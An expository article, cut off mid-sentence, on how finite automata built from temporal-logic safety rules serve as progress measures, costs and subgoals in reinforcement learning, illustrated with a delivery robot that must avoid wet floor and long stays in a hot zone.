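# Automata for safety constraints as progress measures in reinforcement learning

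## Reinforcement learning, safety rules and finite automata

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safety rules for the agent often depend on what happens over time. For example, a motor may run hot for a few seconds but not for a minute, and a vehicle may enter a junction only after the light has turned green. A finite automaton, a machine that has a fixed number of states and changes state with each symbol it reads, can track such a rule while the agent acts. Its current state records how much of a task remains or how close the agent is to breaking the rule. Researchers convert this state into a number, called a progress measure, and use it to adjust rewards, define costs, steer exploration and override dangerous actions.

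### Rewards, policies and costs

The standard model of the agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition kernel $P(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ that assigns a number to each such step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that transitions and rewards do not depend on anything before the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. When there are too many states to list, as with camera images or joint angles, a neural policy uses a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs the action probabilities.

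The agent tries to make its discounted return large:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and the Q-function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same average with the first action fixed at $a$. Q-learning keeps an estimate for every state-action pair. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate in the next state. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a different one to explore.

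If a designer subtracts a penalty from the reward for each accident, a large enough reward can still pay for an accident. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two apart. In the version that Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, build on, each constraint has its own cost function $c$ and its own limit $d$, and the agent solves

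$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return and $J_c$ the expected total cost. Both are averages over many runs. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, object that a limit on an average does not guarantee that the unsafe event never happens. Suppose the cost is 1 at the moment a run first breaks the rule. Without discounting, a limit of 0.05 then permits a violation in one run out of twenty. With a discount factor of 0.99 it permits more than that, since a violation at step 100 adds only about 0.37 to the total. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore put the requirement on the safety probability, the probability that the policy never breaks the rule at all, and ask that it stay above $1-\epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$ of the user's choosing.

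### Why the current state is not enough

For example, a delivery robot on a grid might move one cell or wait at each step. It must fetch a parcel from a shelf and bring it to a desk without touching wet floor. It must also never spend three consecutive steps in a hot zone.

A reward that depends only on the current step cannot express the hot-zone rule. Suppose the robot starts in a hot cell $c$ and waits there twice, so that it is in $c$ at steps 0, 1 and 2. The first wait is legal and the second breaks the rule, but both are the same transition, from $c$ to $c$ by waiting, so $R(c, \text{wait}, c)$ must be the same for both. A penalty on this transition would also punish a stay of two steps, which the rule allows, and without one, the violation goes unpunished. A small penalty on every hot step does not help either, because a robot that crosses the zone ten times, spending one step in it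 each time, would be penalized more than a robot that breaks the rule once.

The policy has the same problem as the reward. Suppose the robot's best option is to wait in $c$ exactly once, for a door to open, and then leave. A policy whose only input is the current cell must wait with the same probability $p$ each time. If $p=1$, it always breaks the rule. If $p=0.5$, it breaks the rule a quarter of the time, and half the time it leaves before the door opens. Goodall and Belardinelli note more generally that, for rules more complex than "never enter this state", a policy without memory may fail to meet the safety bound or get less reward than it could.

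This difficulty is old and not limited to safety. In *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) give the examples of closing a door whenever someone has opened it and bringing coffee only after a request. Later work, including *Do It for HER* (2026) and *RLAF* (2025), calls the model a non-Markovian reward decision process, an MDP whose reward is a function of the whole history of states and actions. Standard learning methods do not apply to it directly.

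Giving the policy the last three observations would be enough for the hot zone, but not for the coffee, since the request may have come any number of steps earlier. Giving it the entire history always works in principle, but the input then grows without end and almost never repeats, and most of it is irrelevant to the rule. For the hot zone, the robot only needs to know how many consecutive steps it has just spent there, and an automaton can carry this kind of information from one step to the next.

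### Labels, traces and temporal logic

An automaton does not read grid coordinates. It reads labels. The designer first picks a few true-or-false facts (atomic propositions), here *parcel* (the robot is at the shelf and picks the parcel up), *desk*, *wet* and *hot*. The labelling function $L$ maps each environment state to the set of facts that hold in it, so a dry, hot corridor cell gets the label {hot} and an ordinary cell the empty label { }. As the robot moves through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ it produces the trace $L(s_0), L(s_1), L(s_2), \dots$

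Labelling also maps continuous values to a finite set of labels. In an example from *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), the system's output is a real number, and the labelling function assigns it one of three labels: one for outputs from 0 to 3, one for outputs above 3 and up to 10, and one for all other outputs.

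Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual language for writing rules about traces. To the ordinary "not", "and" and "or" it adds operators that refer to later steps:

- **Next** ($\bigcirc p$): $p$ holds one step from now.
- **Always** ($\square p$): $p$ holds now and at every later step.
- **Eventually** ($\lozenge p$): $p$ holds now or at some later step.
- **Until** ($p \,\mathsf{U}\, q$): $q$ holds now or at some later step, and $p$ holds at every step before that.

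Until contains a promise that everyday English leaves open, namely that $q$ really does arrive. The robot's two rules read

$$\square\,\neg(\text{hot} \wedge \bigcirc\text{hot} \wedge \bigcirc\bigcirc\text{hot}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\text{wet}\ \mathsf{U}\ \big(\text{parcel} \wedge (\neg\text{wet}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{desk})\big),$$

provided that shelf and desk stand on dry floor in different cells.

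### Safety, liveness and the bad prefix

The two formulas belong to different families. Informally, a safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, and a liveness property that some "good thing" eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, made the distinction precise in terms of finite runs. A run that violates a safety property does so after finitely many steps, and no continuation can undo the violation. Any finite run can still be extended to satisfy a liveness property.

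*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) defines safety properties using bad prefixes. A bad prefix is a finite trace that no continuation can turn into a trace that satisfies the property, and a property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. For the hot-zone rule, the bad prefixes are the finite traces that contain *hot* three times in a row. A good prefix is a finite trace after which the property holds whatever follows, and a property is a co-safety property if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. The robot's delivery task is a co-safety property because nothing can undo a clean delivery.

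The wording of a rule is a poor guide to whether it is a safety or a liveness property. "The robot must eventually deliver" is a liveness property, but "the robot must deliver within 30 steps" is a safety property, because once 30 steps pass without a delivery, nothing that happens later can satisfy the rule. Many requirements combine both kinds, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. The delivery task, for example, combines the safety property "no wet floor before delivery" with the liveness property that the robot eventually delivers.

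Whether a prefix is bad depends only on its labels. A robot that has spent two steps in the hot zone has not yet produced a bad prefix, because the next label could be cool. But if the robot is in the middle of a wide hot room, three cells from the nearest cool one, it is certain to violate the rule. Goodall and Belardinelli separate the two notions because a state not marked "unsafe" may still leave the agent with a high and unavoidable probability of reaching one that is.

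### Two automata for one robot

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has finitely many states, which form the set $Q$, and starts in one of them, $q_0$. It reads symbols from an alphabet $\Sigma$, which here contains every possible label. For each state and label, the transition function $\delta$ gives exactly one next state. Some of the states are accepting, and these form the set $F$. The automaton accepts a finite trace if reading the trace from $q_0$ ends in a state in $F$.

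The robot needs two automata. The task automaton accepts traces in which the robot completes the delivery. The safety automaton accepts exactly the bad prefixes of the hot-zone rule, so reaching one of its accepting states means the robot has violated the rule.

| State | Meaning | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| t0 | no parcel yet | *parcel* leads to t1, *wet* to tx |
| t1 | parcel held | *desk* leads to t2, *wet* to tx |
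| t2 | delivered (accepting) | none out |
| tx | failed | none out |
| h0 | not in the hot zone | *hot* leads to h1 |
| h1 | one hot step | *hot* leads to h2, a cool step to h0 |
| h2 | two hot steps in a row | *hot* leads to h3, a cool step to h0 |
| h3 | violated (accepting) | none out |

The automaton stays in its current state on any label the table does not list. The state tx is a failure sink with no path to t2. Quint and colleagues use a closely related automaton in Atari games, where one of their constraints forbids moving in the same direction four times in a row.

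Here is a short run. The shelf stands inside a hot zone, and a second hot zone lies on the way to the desk.

| Step | Label | Task automaton | Safety automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | { } | t0 | h0 |
| 1 | {hot} | t0 | h1 |
| 2 | {hot, parcel} | t1 | h2 |
| 3 | { } | t1 | h0 |
| 4 | {hot} | t1 | h1 |
| 5 | {hot} | t1 | h2 |
| 6 | {desk} | t2 | h0 |

The robot delivers the parcel and spends four steps in the heat without breaking the rule, though it twice comes within one step of breaking it. If it had paused at the shelf for one step after picking up the parcel, the safety automaton would have gone to h3 at step 3 and stayed there, while the task automaton would still have reached t2, one step late. A puddle at step 3 would instead have sent the task automaton to tx, where the delivery has permanently failed, without breaking the hot-zone rule.

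### The product MDP

To give the agent the missing memory, one runs the automaton alongside the environment and treats the pair as a single state. The product MDP has states $(s,q)$, the same actions as before, and the transition rule

$$P^{\otimes}\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big) = \begin{cases} P(s,a,s') & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The environment first moves from $s$ to $s'$ according to its transition probabilities. The automaton then reads the label of $s'$ and takes the one transition defined for that label, so only the environment's move is random.

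The two waits in the hot cell $c$ are now different transitions. The first leads from $(c, \text{h1})$ to $(c, \text{h2})$ and the second from $(c, \text{h2})$ to $(c, \text{h3})$, so a cost of 1 for entering h3 applies only to the second. Rewards and transitions are Markovian again, and ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning apply. A memoryless policy on the product can act as a policy with memory in the original environment, since it can wait in $c$ when the automaton is in h1 and leave when it is in h2. Computing the safety probability becomes a simple reachability problem, because it equals one minus the probability of ever reaching a product state whose automaton part is accepting.

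Definitions differ on whether the automaton reads the label of the first state, which can shift a count by one step. Goodall and Belardinelli let the automaton read this label before the agent acts, so a robot that starts in a hot cell starts with the automaton in h1. The tables above follow this convention. In the product defined in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025), every run starts in $q_0$ and the automaton first reads the label of the second state. A robot that starts in the heat could then stay there for three steps while the automaton only reaches h2.

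Taking the product increases the number of states. For the robot, with both automata, a grid of 100 cells becomes up to $100 \times 4 \times 4 = 1{,}600$ states. A simple prohibition such as "never touch lava" needs two automaton states. Deadlines need more because the automaton has to count steps. One rule in Goodall and Belardinelli's gridworlds requires the agent, once it enters a certain kind of cell, to reach another kind and remain there for two steps, all within ten steps. This rule needs 22 automaton states, which turns a grid of 225 cells into 4,950 product states. Their rule for the Atari game Seaquest, that a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, needs 31 automaton states.

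A neural policy can take the automaton state as an extra input, so the product does not have to be stored as a table. Quint and colleagues encode the state as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the current state. They tested this on twelve tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments, using a standard algorithm that adjusts the penalty for violations during training. The extra input reduced violations late in training in nine tasks and increased them in the other three. In one task, violations fell from about 50% to about 4% of the unconstrained agent's level. However, the automaton in these tasks tracked the distance to the closest hazard, which the robot's sensors already report, so the results are weaker evidence for the value of memory than they seem.

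A recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step, can also learn the needed memory by itself. Goodall and Belardinelli rely on this in their deep-learning experiments instead of building the product. However, the learned memory is a vector of numbers, with no labelled states and no edges to count.

### No goal in a safety rule

Measuring progress by counting edges requires a target state. The task automaton has one, t2, which marks success. The robot is two events away from it at t0 and one event away at t1, so a learner can receive credit for getting closer. The safety automaton has no such target. Its only accepting state, h3, marks a violation, and an algorithm that treated h3 as a goal would train the robot to overheat.

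A safety rule does not mark one permitted state as better than another, though the term "accepting" can obscure this. *The Logical Options Framework* (2021) represents a safety property by an automaton that reads infinite traces and accepts those that comply, and every state in it is accepting. In an automaton for bad prefixes, an accepting state instead marks a violation. A robot that stays in a cool corner forever satisfies the hot-zone rule, and so does one that forever cycles from h0 to h1 to h2 and back.

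Safety and liveness properties are also proved differently. Alpern and Schneider connect safety with invariance arguments, in which one finds a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, such as "whenever the automaton is in h2, a cool cell is within reach". A liveness proof needs a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of steps left to the desk. This quantity is a distance to a goal, and a safety proof does not need one.

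A pure safety rule supplies only a distance to violation, which the agent should keep above zero. There is a distance to reduce only if the designer adds a goal, which may be a task, as with the parcel, or a state to return to, as when Goodall and Belardinelli reward an agent for getting back to the automaton's initial state quickly. Rewarding a quick return goes beyond the safety rule, which doesn't require the robot to hurry back to h0. If the robot's best route to the desk runs through two hot cells in a row, a large enough reward for returning to h0 will make it take a longer route.

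## From a written constraint to an automaton

A program can derive the robot's two automata from the formulas, so nobody has to draw them by hand. One way is formula progression, in which the program reads a label, rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy, and repeats this for every label that could come next. Each distinct formula becomes a state of the automaton.

### Rewriting the robot's two rules

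A fact such as *hot* becomes true if the current label contains it and false if not. A formula $\bigcirc\varphi$ becomes $\varphi$, since the next step is about to be the current one. "Always" and "until" split into a part about the current label and a part about the future. With $\varphi'$ for the rewritten form of $\varphi$, the rules are

$$\square\varphi \;\to\; \varphi' \wedge \square\varphi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi \;\to\; \psi' \vee \big(\varphi' \wedge (\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi)\big).$$

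Let $H$ stand for the hot-zone rule, $\square\,\neg(\text{hot} \wedge \bigcirc\text{hot} \wedge \bigcirc\bigcirc\text{hot})$. A cool step makes the bracket false, so nothing is left over and the remainder is $H$ again. Hot steps leave something behind:

| State | Remainder | After a hot step | After a cool step |
|---|---|---|---|
| h0 | $H$ | $\neg(\text{hot} \wedge \bigcirc\text{hot}) \wedge H$ | $H$ |
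| h1 | $\neg(\text{hot} \wedge \bigcirc\text{hot}) \wedge H$ | $\neg\text{hot} \wedge H$ | $H$ |
| h2 | $\neg\text{hot} \wedge H$ | false | $H$ |
| h3 | false | false | false |

Before simplification, the second hot step produces $\neg\text{hot} \wedge \neg(\text{hot} \wedge \bigcirc\text{hot}) \wedge H$. The table omits the middle part because $\neg\text{hot}$ already implies it.

The delivery task shows why such simplification matters. Write $D$ for $\neg\text{wet}\,\mathsf{U}\,\text{desk}$ and $T$ for the whole task, $\neg\text{wet}\,\mathsf{U}\,(\text{parcel} \wedge D)$. An ordinary label leaves $T$ unchanged, and a wet one turns it into false. The label {parcel} turns it into $D \vee T$, which means the robot must either reach the desk dry from here or start again with another pickup. Any trace that satisfies $T$ also satisfies $D$, because a robot that stays dry until the pickup, and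 from there until the desk, has stayed dry all the way to the desk. So $D \vee T$ is equivalent to $D$, and the program merges the two. Without merging, it might never stop, because every further *parcel* label would add another copy of $D$. From $D$, reaching the desk leads to true and wet floor leads to false. The four remainders $T$, $D$, true and false are the states t0, t1, t2 and tx.

The last step is to mark the states. In the safety automaton, false is the accepting state, because a trace that reaches it is a bad prefix. In the task automaton, true is the accepting state and false is the failure sink. The program has to compare remainders by meaning here too. No trace satisfies $\bigcirc\text{hot} \wedge \bigcirc\neg\text{hot}$, but a program that checks only for the literal formula "false" would detect this one step late.

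Progression also shows what a formula permits by accident. With the label {wet, desk}, $D$ becomes true, because "until" does not require its first part to hold at the step where its second part becomes true. Reaching a desk on wet floor would therefore count as a clean delivery, which is why the formula came with the proviso that the desk stands on dry floor. Writing $\neg\text{wet}\,\mathsf{U}\,(\text{desk} \wedge \neg\text{wet})$ makes the proviso unnecessary.

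A designer who prefers regular expressions can write the bad prefixes of the hot-zone rule as $\Sigma^*\,\text{hot}\;\text{hot}\;\text{hot}\;\Sigma^*$, where $\Sigma^*$ stands for any string of labels. The standard translation tracks the set of positions in the expression that the trace could have reached. The set starts as {0}. Successive hot steps extend it to {0,1}, {0,1,2} and {0,1,2,3}, and a cool step before position 3 is reached resets it to {0}. Once position 3 is in the set it stays there, so the set can then only be {0,3}, {0,1,3} or {0,1,2,3}. All three accept whatever follows, so the program merges them into h3 and arrives at the same four states.

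In practice, a software library translates the temporal-logic formula into an automaton, and Manganaris and colleagues use one called SPOT. Each transition in the automaton has a guard, which is a condition on the label such as $\text{parcel} \wedge \neg\text{wet}$. The robot's four facts allow 16 labels, and one guard can cover many of them.

### Which automaton fits which formula

For properties written in linear temporal logic, a deterministic finite automaton can recognize the bad prefixes of a safety property or the good prefixes of a co-safety property. Goodall and Belardinelli state their method for regular safety properties, whose bad prefixes a finite automaton can recognize. This class includes more safety properties than the logic can express, but it excludes some, such as "Never drop off more parcels than you have picked up". No finite automaton can track this rule, because the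 number of parcels in hand can grow without limit. The rule becomes regular if the robot can carry at most five parcels.

Many tasks end, and LTLf is a version of the logic for their finite traces. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) uses LTLf together with an extension called LDLf, which can express any property that a regular expression can. For instance, LDLf can require that the robot cross a corridor an even number of times, which LTLf cannot. A formula in either logic translates into a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the finite traces that satisfy it. For the hot-zone rule, this automaton has the same four states with the opposite marks, so h0, h1 and h2 accept and h3 does not.

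Some formulas also change meaning on a finite trace. On an infinite trace, $\square\lozenge\,\text{charge}$ requires the robot to return to its charger again and again. On a finite trace, the formula only requires the robot to be at the charger at the last step, because no later visit is possible after that step.

A task that recurs forever therefore needs an automaton for infinite traces. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if the run passes through accepting states infinitely often. Two states are enough for the charger task, and the run enters the accepting one at each visit. Manganaris and colleagues use deterministic Büchi automata and list this restriction as a limitation of their method. These automata cannot express $\lozenge\square\,\text{cool}$, "eventually stay in the cool room for good", because a deterministic automaton's state depends only on the trace so far, which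 doesn't determine whether an entry into the cool room is the last.

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton handles this case by guessing when to jump from its first part to its second. It can jump at any time and is deterministic afterward. In reinforcement learning, the jump can be an extra action for the agent. The robot takes this action when it intends to stay in the cool room, and if it later leaves, the automaton enters a sink state.

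These differences affect what the distances to acceptance and violation mean. No state in a Büchi automaton completes the task, so the distance to acceptance is only the distance to the next accepting visit. For the patrolling robot, it drops to zero at the charger and jumps back up when the robot leaves. The distance to violation keeps its meaning in a deterministic Büchi automaton, because a state from which the run can no longer visit accepting states infinitely often marks a bad prefix. In a limit-deterministic automaton, a sink may only mean that the robot guessed too early. A robot that leaves the cool room once and later returns for good satisfies the formula, but its run ends in the sink if it made the guess before leaving.

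### Safety conditions and subgoals from one automaton

The robot has a separate automaton for each rule. Manganaris and colleagues' method, Automaton Constrained Q-Learning (ACQL), instead starts from a single automaton for the whole specification and derives from each state what the agent must avoid there and what it should aim for.

ACQL first finds the failure sinks. For each state $q$, it negates the guard of every transition from $q$ into a failure sink and joins the negated guards with "and" to form the safety condition $S(q)$. It then joins the guards of the remaining transitions out of $q$ with "or" to form $O(q)$, the condition the agent has to meet to move on. It keeps only the facts in $O(q)$ that the designer has declared to be subgoals, each of which corresponds to a place or configuration the agent can aim for.

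The robot's task automaton gives the following:

| State | Guard into the failure sink | Safety condition | Remaining guard | Subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | wet | $\neg\text{wet}$ | parcel | shelf |
| t1 | wet | $\neg\text{wet}$ | desk | desk |
| t2 | none | true (no restriction) | none | desk |

The full guard from t0 to t1 is $\text{parcel} \wedge \neg\text{wet}$, but the safety condition already covers $\neg\text{wet}$, so only $\text{parcel}$ remains. The accepting state t2 has no transition to another state, so its subgoal comes from the transition into it and specifies where the agent should stay.

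Safety conditions can change from state to state. Suppose the robot has to stay dry only until it has the parcel, as in $\neg\text{wet}\,\mathsf{U}\,(\text{parcel} \wedge \lozenge\,\text{desk})$. Then no transition leads from t1 to the sink, so the safety condition of t1 is true. Manganaris and colleagues give an example in which an agent must avoid a region until it reaches either of two goals, and must then reach a third. The region is forbidden in the initial state, which has two subgoals, but nothing is forbidden in the next state, which has one.

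Adding the hot-zone rule to the same formula exposes two weaknesses. Of the 16 pairs of task state and heat state, 7 contain tx or h3 and merge into a single failure sink, so the combined automaton has 10 states. The merged sink no longer shows whether the robot spoiled the delivery or overheated. The safety conditions also cover only the next step. In (t0, h2) the condition is $\neg\text{wet} \wedge \neg\text{hot}$, but in (t0, h1) it is only $\neg\text{wet}$. A robot in the middle of the wide hot room after one hot step therefore still meets its safety condition. ACQL has to learn such dangers from experience by training a network to predict the worst safety value over the rest of the run.

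A rule that counts steps also makes the subgoals harder to extract. In (t0, h0), the condition for moving on is *parcel* or *hot*, because a hot step also changes the state. The designer's list of subgoals removes *hot*. In (t0, h1), every safe label changes the state, whether hot or cool, so the joined condition simplifies to true and *parcel* disappears. A program would have to recover the subgoal from the individual guards before simplifying. None of the five task types in the paper's main comparison contains a rule that counts steps, so the experiments do not show how well the extraction works with one.

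### How large the automaton gets

Progression bounds the number of states, because every remainder combines parts of the original formula using "and", "or" and "not". A formula with $n$ parts has at most $2^{2^n}$ such combinations that differ in meaning. For $n=4$ that is 65,536, and for $n=5$ it is more than four billion. De Giacomo and colleagues note that the automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. The automata for the robot's formulas have four states each, far below the bound.

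Large automata more often come from time limits. The automaton for the 30-step diver rule in Seaquest, $\square(\text{diver} \to \lozenge^{\le 30}\,\text{surface})$, needs one idle state for when no deadline is running. It needs 30 more to track the steps remaining after a pickup, one for each number from 30 down to 1. These 31 states match the figure Goodall and Belardinelli give. The state for a missed deadline brings the total to 32.

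Because each time step needs its own state, the automaton's size depends on how often the agent acts. If a motor may run hot for a minute and its controller acts 20 times a second, the automaton must count to 1,200. The state counts for independent deadlines multiply, so two separate 30-step deadlines need $31 \times 31 = 961$ states before adding any states for violations.

The diver rule needs only one counter. If the submarine picks up a second diver while the first deadline is running, the automaton can ignore the new deadline, because surfacing in time for the first diver also satisfies the rule for the second. A rule about an exact delay can need many more states, because the automaton must track each delay separately. Suppose that whenever a signal shows red, a train crosses the track exactly ten steps later, and the robot must not be on the track then. The signal may show red at any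 step, so the automaton has to remember for each of the next ten steps whether a train is due. That takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states, plus one for the violation.

### Clocks instead of counting states

*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) proposes timed reward machines. A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs rewards on its transitions. The timed version counts time with clocks instead of states. A guard can compare a clock with a constant, and a transition can reset clocks to zero. With one clock $x$, the diver rule needs only three states (idle, waiting and violated). A pickup resets $x$ and moves the machine from idle to waiting. Surfacing while $x \le 30$ moves it back to idle. If $x$ exceeds 30 first, it moves to violated.

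This makes the rule easier to write and change, since a longer deadline changes only one number, but it does not shrink the learning problem. When clocks count whole steps, each state of the product MDP combines the environment state, the machine state and the value of every clock. Clock values go up to the largest constant in any guard, with one extra value for anything larger. The diver rule has 32 clock values and three machine states, which gives up to 96 combinations for each environment state, three times as many as with the plain automaton. Roy and colleagues prove that Q-learning on this product converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions.

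Timed reward machines also let the agent choose when to act, by pairing each ordinary action with a waiting time. For example, a taxi can earn extra reward for driving slowly but must still collect its passenger by time 14. The transition probabilities in the product depend only on the environment state and the ordinary action, so the environment does not change while the agent waits. This assumption suits a taxi on an otherwise empty grid, but not a submarine among enemies that keep moving while it waits.

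With real-valued clocks, an optimal policy may not exist. Roy and colleagues give an example in which the agent should wait as briefly as possible, but not zero time. Its return approaches 11.3 as the wait shrinks, but drops to about −3.7 if it does not wait. With whole time steps, waiting one step does no better, returning about −4.1. Finer time steps would help, but they enlarge both the state space and the set of waiting times. The paper therefore also develops a coarser abstraction that considers only waits that bring the clocks very close to whole numbers.

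### Restraining bolts

The person who writes the rules need not be the person who builds the agent. De Giacomo and colleagues use a "restraining bolt", named after the device that owners in *Star Wars* attach to a droid to limit what it does. An authority writes rules $\varphi_i$ in LTLf or LDLf over facts that it observes with its own sensors, and attaches a reward $r_i$ to each rule. The agent never sees these facts; the bolt gives it only the rewards and, as an extra input, the current state of each rule's automaton.

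One of their examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot perceives its own position and the positions of the people and items, and it learns from its own reward to bring any item to anyone. The bolt has access to each person's identity, age and the items they have already received. The bolt's rule is that everyone gets exactly one drink and one snack, and that minors get no alcohol.

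The main theorem reduces this arrangement to ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent learns on states $(q_1, \dots, q_m, s)$, which combine the automaton states with its own features, and receives the reward

$$R_{\text{agent}}(s,a,s') + \sum_{i:\, q_i' \in F_i} r_i,$$

where $F_i$ is the set of accepting states of rule $i$'s automaton. According to the theorem, an optimal policy for this process is optimal for the agent and bolt together, and nobody has to model how the agent's features relate to the bolt's.

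The proof drops the bolt's current facts from the transition probabilities, on the grounds that the next automaton state depends only on the current one and the next facts. This step is not always valid, because the next facts may depend on the current ones. Suppose the bolt can detect which of two corridors has a puddle but the agent cannot. The agent's position and automaton state are then the same in both cases, but the risk differs, so an agent that passed a warning sign some steps earlier would do better to remember it. The reduction is valid when adding the hidden facts to the automaton state and the agent's own features would not improve predictions of the next facts.

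Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees the highest total reward, which may not come from obeying the rule. If the robot gets a reward of 10 for taking a shortcut through the hot zone and the bolt gives it 5 for staying out, the optimal policy takes the shortcut. The bolt's designer therefore needs to know roughly how large the agent's own rewards are, and De Giacomo and colleagues do not address how to choose the right scale for the bolt's rewards. They say that they do not guarantee compliance during training or strict compliance afterwards, since an authority can write rules that the agent cannot keep.

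A trace satisfies a prohibition from its first step, so with the formula above the agent would receive the bolt's reward at every step until a violation. To give the reward only once, the designer can add a fact called *Done*, which becomes true when the episode ends, and make the rule require *Done*.

The experiments show that separating the features can work. In the game Breakout, the bolt required the agent to clear the columns of bricks from left to right, although the agent observed only the paddle and the ball. The same bolt worked for an agent that could only move the paddle and for one that could also shoot at the bricks. In the party simulation, with two guests and four deliveries, the robot found a policy that kept the rules after about a minute. But De Giacomo and colleagues chose each experiment's time limit so that training always produced a compliant policy, so the results are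 weak evidence of how reliably the method succeeds under a fixed budget. The bolt in these experiments also gave part of its reward early, as the agent advanced through the automaton, but the paper omits the details for lack of space.

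## Counting the steps left in the automaton

An automaton is a directed graph, so a program can measure progress by counting the edges between the current state and a target state. Write $\delta(q,w)$ for the state that the automaton reaches from $q$ after reading the finite trace $w$, and $|w|$ for the length of $w$. Three distances are in use:

- **Distance to acceptance**, in a task automaton: $\min\{|w| : \delta(q,w) \in F\}$.
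- **Distance to violation**, in a safety automaton: $\min\{|w| : \delta(q,w) \in F\}$.
- **Return distance**, in a safety automaton: $\min\{|w| : \delta(q,w) = q_0\}$.

The distances to acceptance and to violation share a formula because $F$ marks success in a task automaton and violation in a safety automaton. If no trace leads to the target, the distance is infinite.

Breadth-first search finds these distances in one pass. It gives the target states distance 0 and then follows the edges backwards. Every state with an edge into a target gets 1, every remaining state with an edge into one of those gets 2, and so on. In the robot's task automaton, t2 gets 0, t1 gets 1 and t0 gets 2. The search never reaches the failure sink tx, whose distance stays infinite. The safety automaton gives:

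| State | Distance to violation | Return distance |
|---|---|---|
| h0 | 3 | 0 |
| h1 | 2 | 1 |
| h2 | 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 0 | infinite |

The distance-to-violation column ranks h2 as more dangerous than h1, but the return-distance column ranks them equally because one cool step leads from either state back to h0. In the seven-step run from the first section, in which the robot crosses two hot zones, the distance to violation goes 3, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 3 and the return distance goes 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. A penalty proportional to the return distance would be the same for the second hot step in each zone as for the first.

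Deadlines widen the gap between the return distance and the distance to violation. In the automaton for the 30-step diver rule, surfacing leads back to the idle state from all 30 waiting states, so the return distance stays at 1 while the distance to violation falls from 30 to 1. The return distance is more useful when meeting an obligation takes several steps. One of the gridworld rules in Goodall and Belardinelli requires the agent to remain in a certain kind of cell for two steps before a deadline. The return distance falls when the agent completes the first step, while the distance to violation only counts down to the deadline.

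Some rules make return impossible. Under the rule "once the robot has touched wet floor, it must never enter the clean room", the return distance becomes infinite when the robot first touches wet floor, even though it has not broken the rule and can still comply forever.

### What the count guarantees

The automaton reads one label per step, so the distance to any target can fall by at most one per step. An agent at distance $k$ therefore needs at least $k$ steps to reach the target, whatever it does and however the environment behaves. The distance can rise by more than one per step. For example, a cool step that takes the robot from h2 back to h0 raises the distance to violation from 1 to 3.

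For violations, this bound is a guarantee that requires no model of the environment. A robot in h0 cannot break the hot-zone rule within the next two steps. The bound is much less useful for tasks. A robot in t0 needs at least two steps to deliver the parcel, but it may need a thousand, or it may be unable to deliver it because the desk is behind a locked door.

### Shortest and longest paths

The distance for t0 is 2 only because the robot's table leaves out the label {parcel, desk}. On that label, formula progression turns the delivery formula into true, because the pickup and the arrival at the desk happen in the same step. An automaton compiled from the formula therefore has an edge from t0 to t2. The robot can never take this edge, because the shelf and the desk are in different cells. But a search over all labels counts it and gives t0 a distance of 1, the same as t1, so picking up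 the parcel no longer counts as progress. The designer can delete the impossible labels before the search, or rewrite the formula with a "next" operator so that the robot has to reach the desk in a later step than the pickup.

Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, encountered this problem in an office gridworld where the agent must fetch coffee and take it to the office without stepping on decorations. In some of their grids the coffee and the office share a cell. The automaton has four states: initial, coffee in hand, success and failure. One edge leads directly from the initial state to success, for grids where both are in the same place. To score a state $u$, they subtract its distance to success, $d(u)$, from the total number of states, $n$:

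$$\Phi(u) = n - d(u).$$

For $d$ they try both the length of the shortest path, $d_{\min}$, and the length of the longest path that visits no state twice, $d_{\max}$.

| State | $\Phi$ with $d_{\min}$ | $\Phi$ with $d_{\max}$ |
|---|---|---|
| initial | 3 | 2 |
| coffee in hand | 3 | 3 |
| success | 4 | 4 |

Fetching the coffee raises the score when the score is based on the longest path to success, but not when it is based on the shortest. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that agents rewarded using the longest path learned faster, except on a task with only one path to success, where the two measures agree.

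In an automaton without cycles, the difference follows from two inequalities. For every edge from $u$ to a state $u'$ that can still reach success,

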